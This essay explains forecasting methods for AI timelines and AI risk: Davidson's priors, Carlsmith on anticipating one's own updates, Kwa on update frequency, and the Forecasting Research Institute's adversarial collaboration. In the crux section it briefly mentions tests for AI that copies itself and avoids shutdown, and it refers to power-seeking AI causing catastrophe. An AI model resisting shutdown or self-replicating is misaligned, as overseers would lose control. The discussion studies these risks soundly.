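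The Institute had already suggested in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. An expert could correct that mistake and still expect AGI to take decades if she thought it required much more than good benchmark scores. But the more she had relied on slow benchmark progress as a reason for a late date, the more she should now move that date earlier.

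### What can we learn from AGI not having arrived?

Each year without AGI is also a result that most forecasters expected. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used Laplace's rule of succession to estimate how much such years should change forecasts. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

The field of AI research began in 1956, so Davidson counted 64 years without AGI by 2020. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson thought these figures were too high. The same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Treating each month as a trial would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

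He kept the method but chose a lower starting probability, using a beta prior with one imaginary success. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, then after n years without success the chance in the next year is

1 / (N + n),

and the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

Davidson's central value for N was 300. He chose it by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects, such as 11 scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years, and he stressed that all his comparisons were fairly weak. With this value, 64 years without AGI lower the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/300 to 1/364. One more year without it lowers the chance to 1/365, a reduction of less than 0.3%, because AGI was already unlikely to arrive in that year.

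The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was then 16/379, or 4.2%. After six more years without AGI, it would be 10/379, or 2.6%. Nearly all of this fall comes from having fewer years left. If we shortened the forecast without updating our estimate of how difficult AGI is, the chance would still fall to 2.7%.

The formulas also show how a forecast date can move later while AI's test scores rise. After n years without success, the median wait is another N + n − 1 years. With each further year without success, a year passes and the remaining median wait grows by a year, so the median date moves about two years later. The model doesn't use test scores, so it can produce this shift without any bad news about AI.

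The starting date also affects the estimates. Davidson considered starting dates of 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers were beginning to represent rational thought with symbols. His estimates for AGI by 2036 were as follows.

| Chance in the first year | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
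| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The start matters less when the first-year chance is low, because years of failure then change the estimate very little.

Calendar years may be the wrong trials to count, since researchers do far more work in some years than in others. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in AI researchers' total work to date. This raised his central estimate from 4% to 8%, because the field was growing quickly and many more such increases would happen before 2036. Counting each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system gave 15%, partly because he also gave weight to starting the count later. He combined the three methods, allowed a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible, and reached an overall estimate of 8%. Other choices he found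 plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's model, called the approach useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the trials don't have to be real events because they are a way of spreading probability over how much time, work or computing power AGI might require. But the choice of distribution still depends on judgement, as his wide range of estimates shows.

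The model also deliberately leaves out how close AI systems are to AGI. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made its near-term estimates too high, since the best systems then were far from AGI. The same omission could now make them too low, because the model does not include the progress in test scores since then. The model's most useful result is that the absence of AGI so far is weak evidence for a very late date. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must rely mainly on some other reason, such as a belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries.

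### Deciding in advance how worried to be

In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave an example about GPT-6, which didn't yet exist. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she gives "doom", an existential catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, a probability of 50%. If it isn't, she gives doom 10%. Her probability of doom before seeing GPT-6 should be

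0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%.

She will probably become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that she will move to 50%. But her forecast can already include most of that worry, leaving only eight percentage points to add when the model is released. If she held these views and found GPT-6 Astra scary smart, she should have moved to 50%. Moving to 80% would require something else she hadn't expected.

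Carlsmith thought that many people don't reason this way, because a future model frightens them less than one they can use. Such a person might say there is only a 20% chance of doom if GPT-6 is scary smart, which would give her an overall estimate of 18%. Then she uses the model, becomes frightened and raises that 20% to 50%. If she could have foreseen this reaction and thinks it would be reasonable, her overall estimate should have been 42% from the start.

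The second condition matters because someone who is afraid of flying may know that a crash will seem much more likely once he is on the plane, yet have no reason to raise his estimate now. Carlsmith tended to trust his future self about AI because he would have seen much more of it by then. He thought he should trust his future self equally if that self turned out to be less worried.

The same reasoning applies to people who are waiting for better evidence. Suppose someone says she will take doom seriously only if a leading scientific journal publishes the argument for it. If she thinks this has a 10% chance of happening and would raise her probability of doom to 1%, her current probability should be at least 0.1%.

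Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. In 2021, he gave a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These figures implied only about an 8% chance of doom if people did develop it. He realised that he would be much more worried than that if he were facing such systems, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. By the 1/x limit, he should have given himself less than a 50% chance of ever making such a large increase.

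He didn't conclude that he should have kept the 5%. He warned against defending an old number just to look consistent, and thought it was better to say "oops" and correct it. He gave the same advice to people who are nearly certain of doom and may later see signs of hope.

A similar dispute arose in late 2026, when many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after a METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but thought they should have made many of these updates months before. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going, and he asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He also worried that some forecasters were now overreacting.

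Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident that the companies' accounts were accurate. She thought METR had a 95% chance of confirming them if they were accurate and a 20% chance if they weren't. A report that confirmed them should raise her confidence to 97.7%. Suppose she also gave AI far beyond human ability a 40% chance of arriving by 2028 if the accounts were accurate and a 10% chance if they weren't. Her overall estimate should then rise from 37% to 39%. A much larger rise would mean that the report contained something else she hadn't expected, or that her earlier estimate had left out something she knew.

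### How often should a forecast change?

Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that small changes in a forecast should be common. Suppose a forecaster's probability of doom starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0 or 100%. Augenblick and Rabin's result implies that the squares of her changes should add up to 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 on average. Each change contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, so she should expect to make 2,500 changes, which is nearly five a week over ten years.

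Kwa didn't think real forecasts should move quite so often, because some evidence arrives in large pieces. He guessed that an ideal market price for doom would move by at least one point in about half of all weeks.

If she starts at 1%, the average number of steps falls to 99. This average is misleading because a few very long series make up most of it. She has a 99% chance of reaching zero before 100%, and a 50% chance of reaching zero on her first step. Larger steps also reduce the average sharply. If she starts at 50% and moves ten points at a time, she should expect only 25 steps.

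Lawrence, a critic, pointed out that a rational forecaster might make hardly any one-point updates. Suppose she gives doom a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning before it happens. Each week without doom lowers her probability by about 0.05 to 0.2 percentage points. Only doom itself would move her forecast by more than a point, so she should expect 0.5 updates that large over the ten years.

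Kwa and Lawrence later agreed that the answer depends on how evidence arrives. They thought the model with no warning was unrealistic, because a well-informed person would almost always get some. They noted that superforecasters make many small updates, and that rounding these off makes their near-term forecasts less accurate. But they advised against trying to change a forecast by one point every week, since someone who concentrates on individual news stories may lose sight of the question.

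Other commenters objected that Kwa had no good reason to choose a random walk or steps of one point. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't determine whether changes are small and frequent or large and rare. Kwa replied that his conclusion didn't need a pure random walk, and gave the example of the stock market, which has occasional large jumps but still often moves by 1% in a week.

Kwa's argument is therefore a reason not to distrust a forecast just because it changes often, but it doesn't show that each new model justifies a one-point update. In the earlier example, even a successful prediction about an important test raised the probability of a catastrophe by only half a point, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

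### Which results would narrow the disagreement?

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that would bring people with very different views of AI closer together. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI spent eight weeks discussing the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

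The Institute asked both groups for *cruxes*, questions, mostly to be answered by 2030, whose answers would change their estimates most on average. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

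Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes. This makes sense because both groups already expected AI to become very powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. If such AI arrived, each group's estimate of a catastrophe could rise to at most its current estimate divided by the chance it gave of such AI, which is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. If both estimates rose to these limits, the groups' disagreement would grow slightly.

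The two groups disagreed more about what powerful AI would do and how quickly. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or lethal technologies. The worried group cared more about progress in *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They would also become less worried if the tests for dangerous abilities found nothing by 2030. The AI incidents of 2026 are closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than another rise in test scores would be.

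Another way to settle the disagreement would be to trust whichever side forecasts the near future better. So far this hasn't worked. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. But 38 questions may be too few to reveal a connection, and most weren't about AI.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, as both groups expected, it will favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only 1.09.
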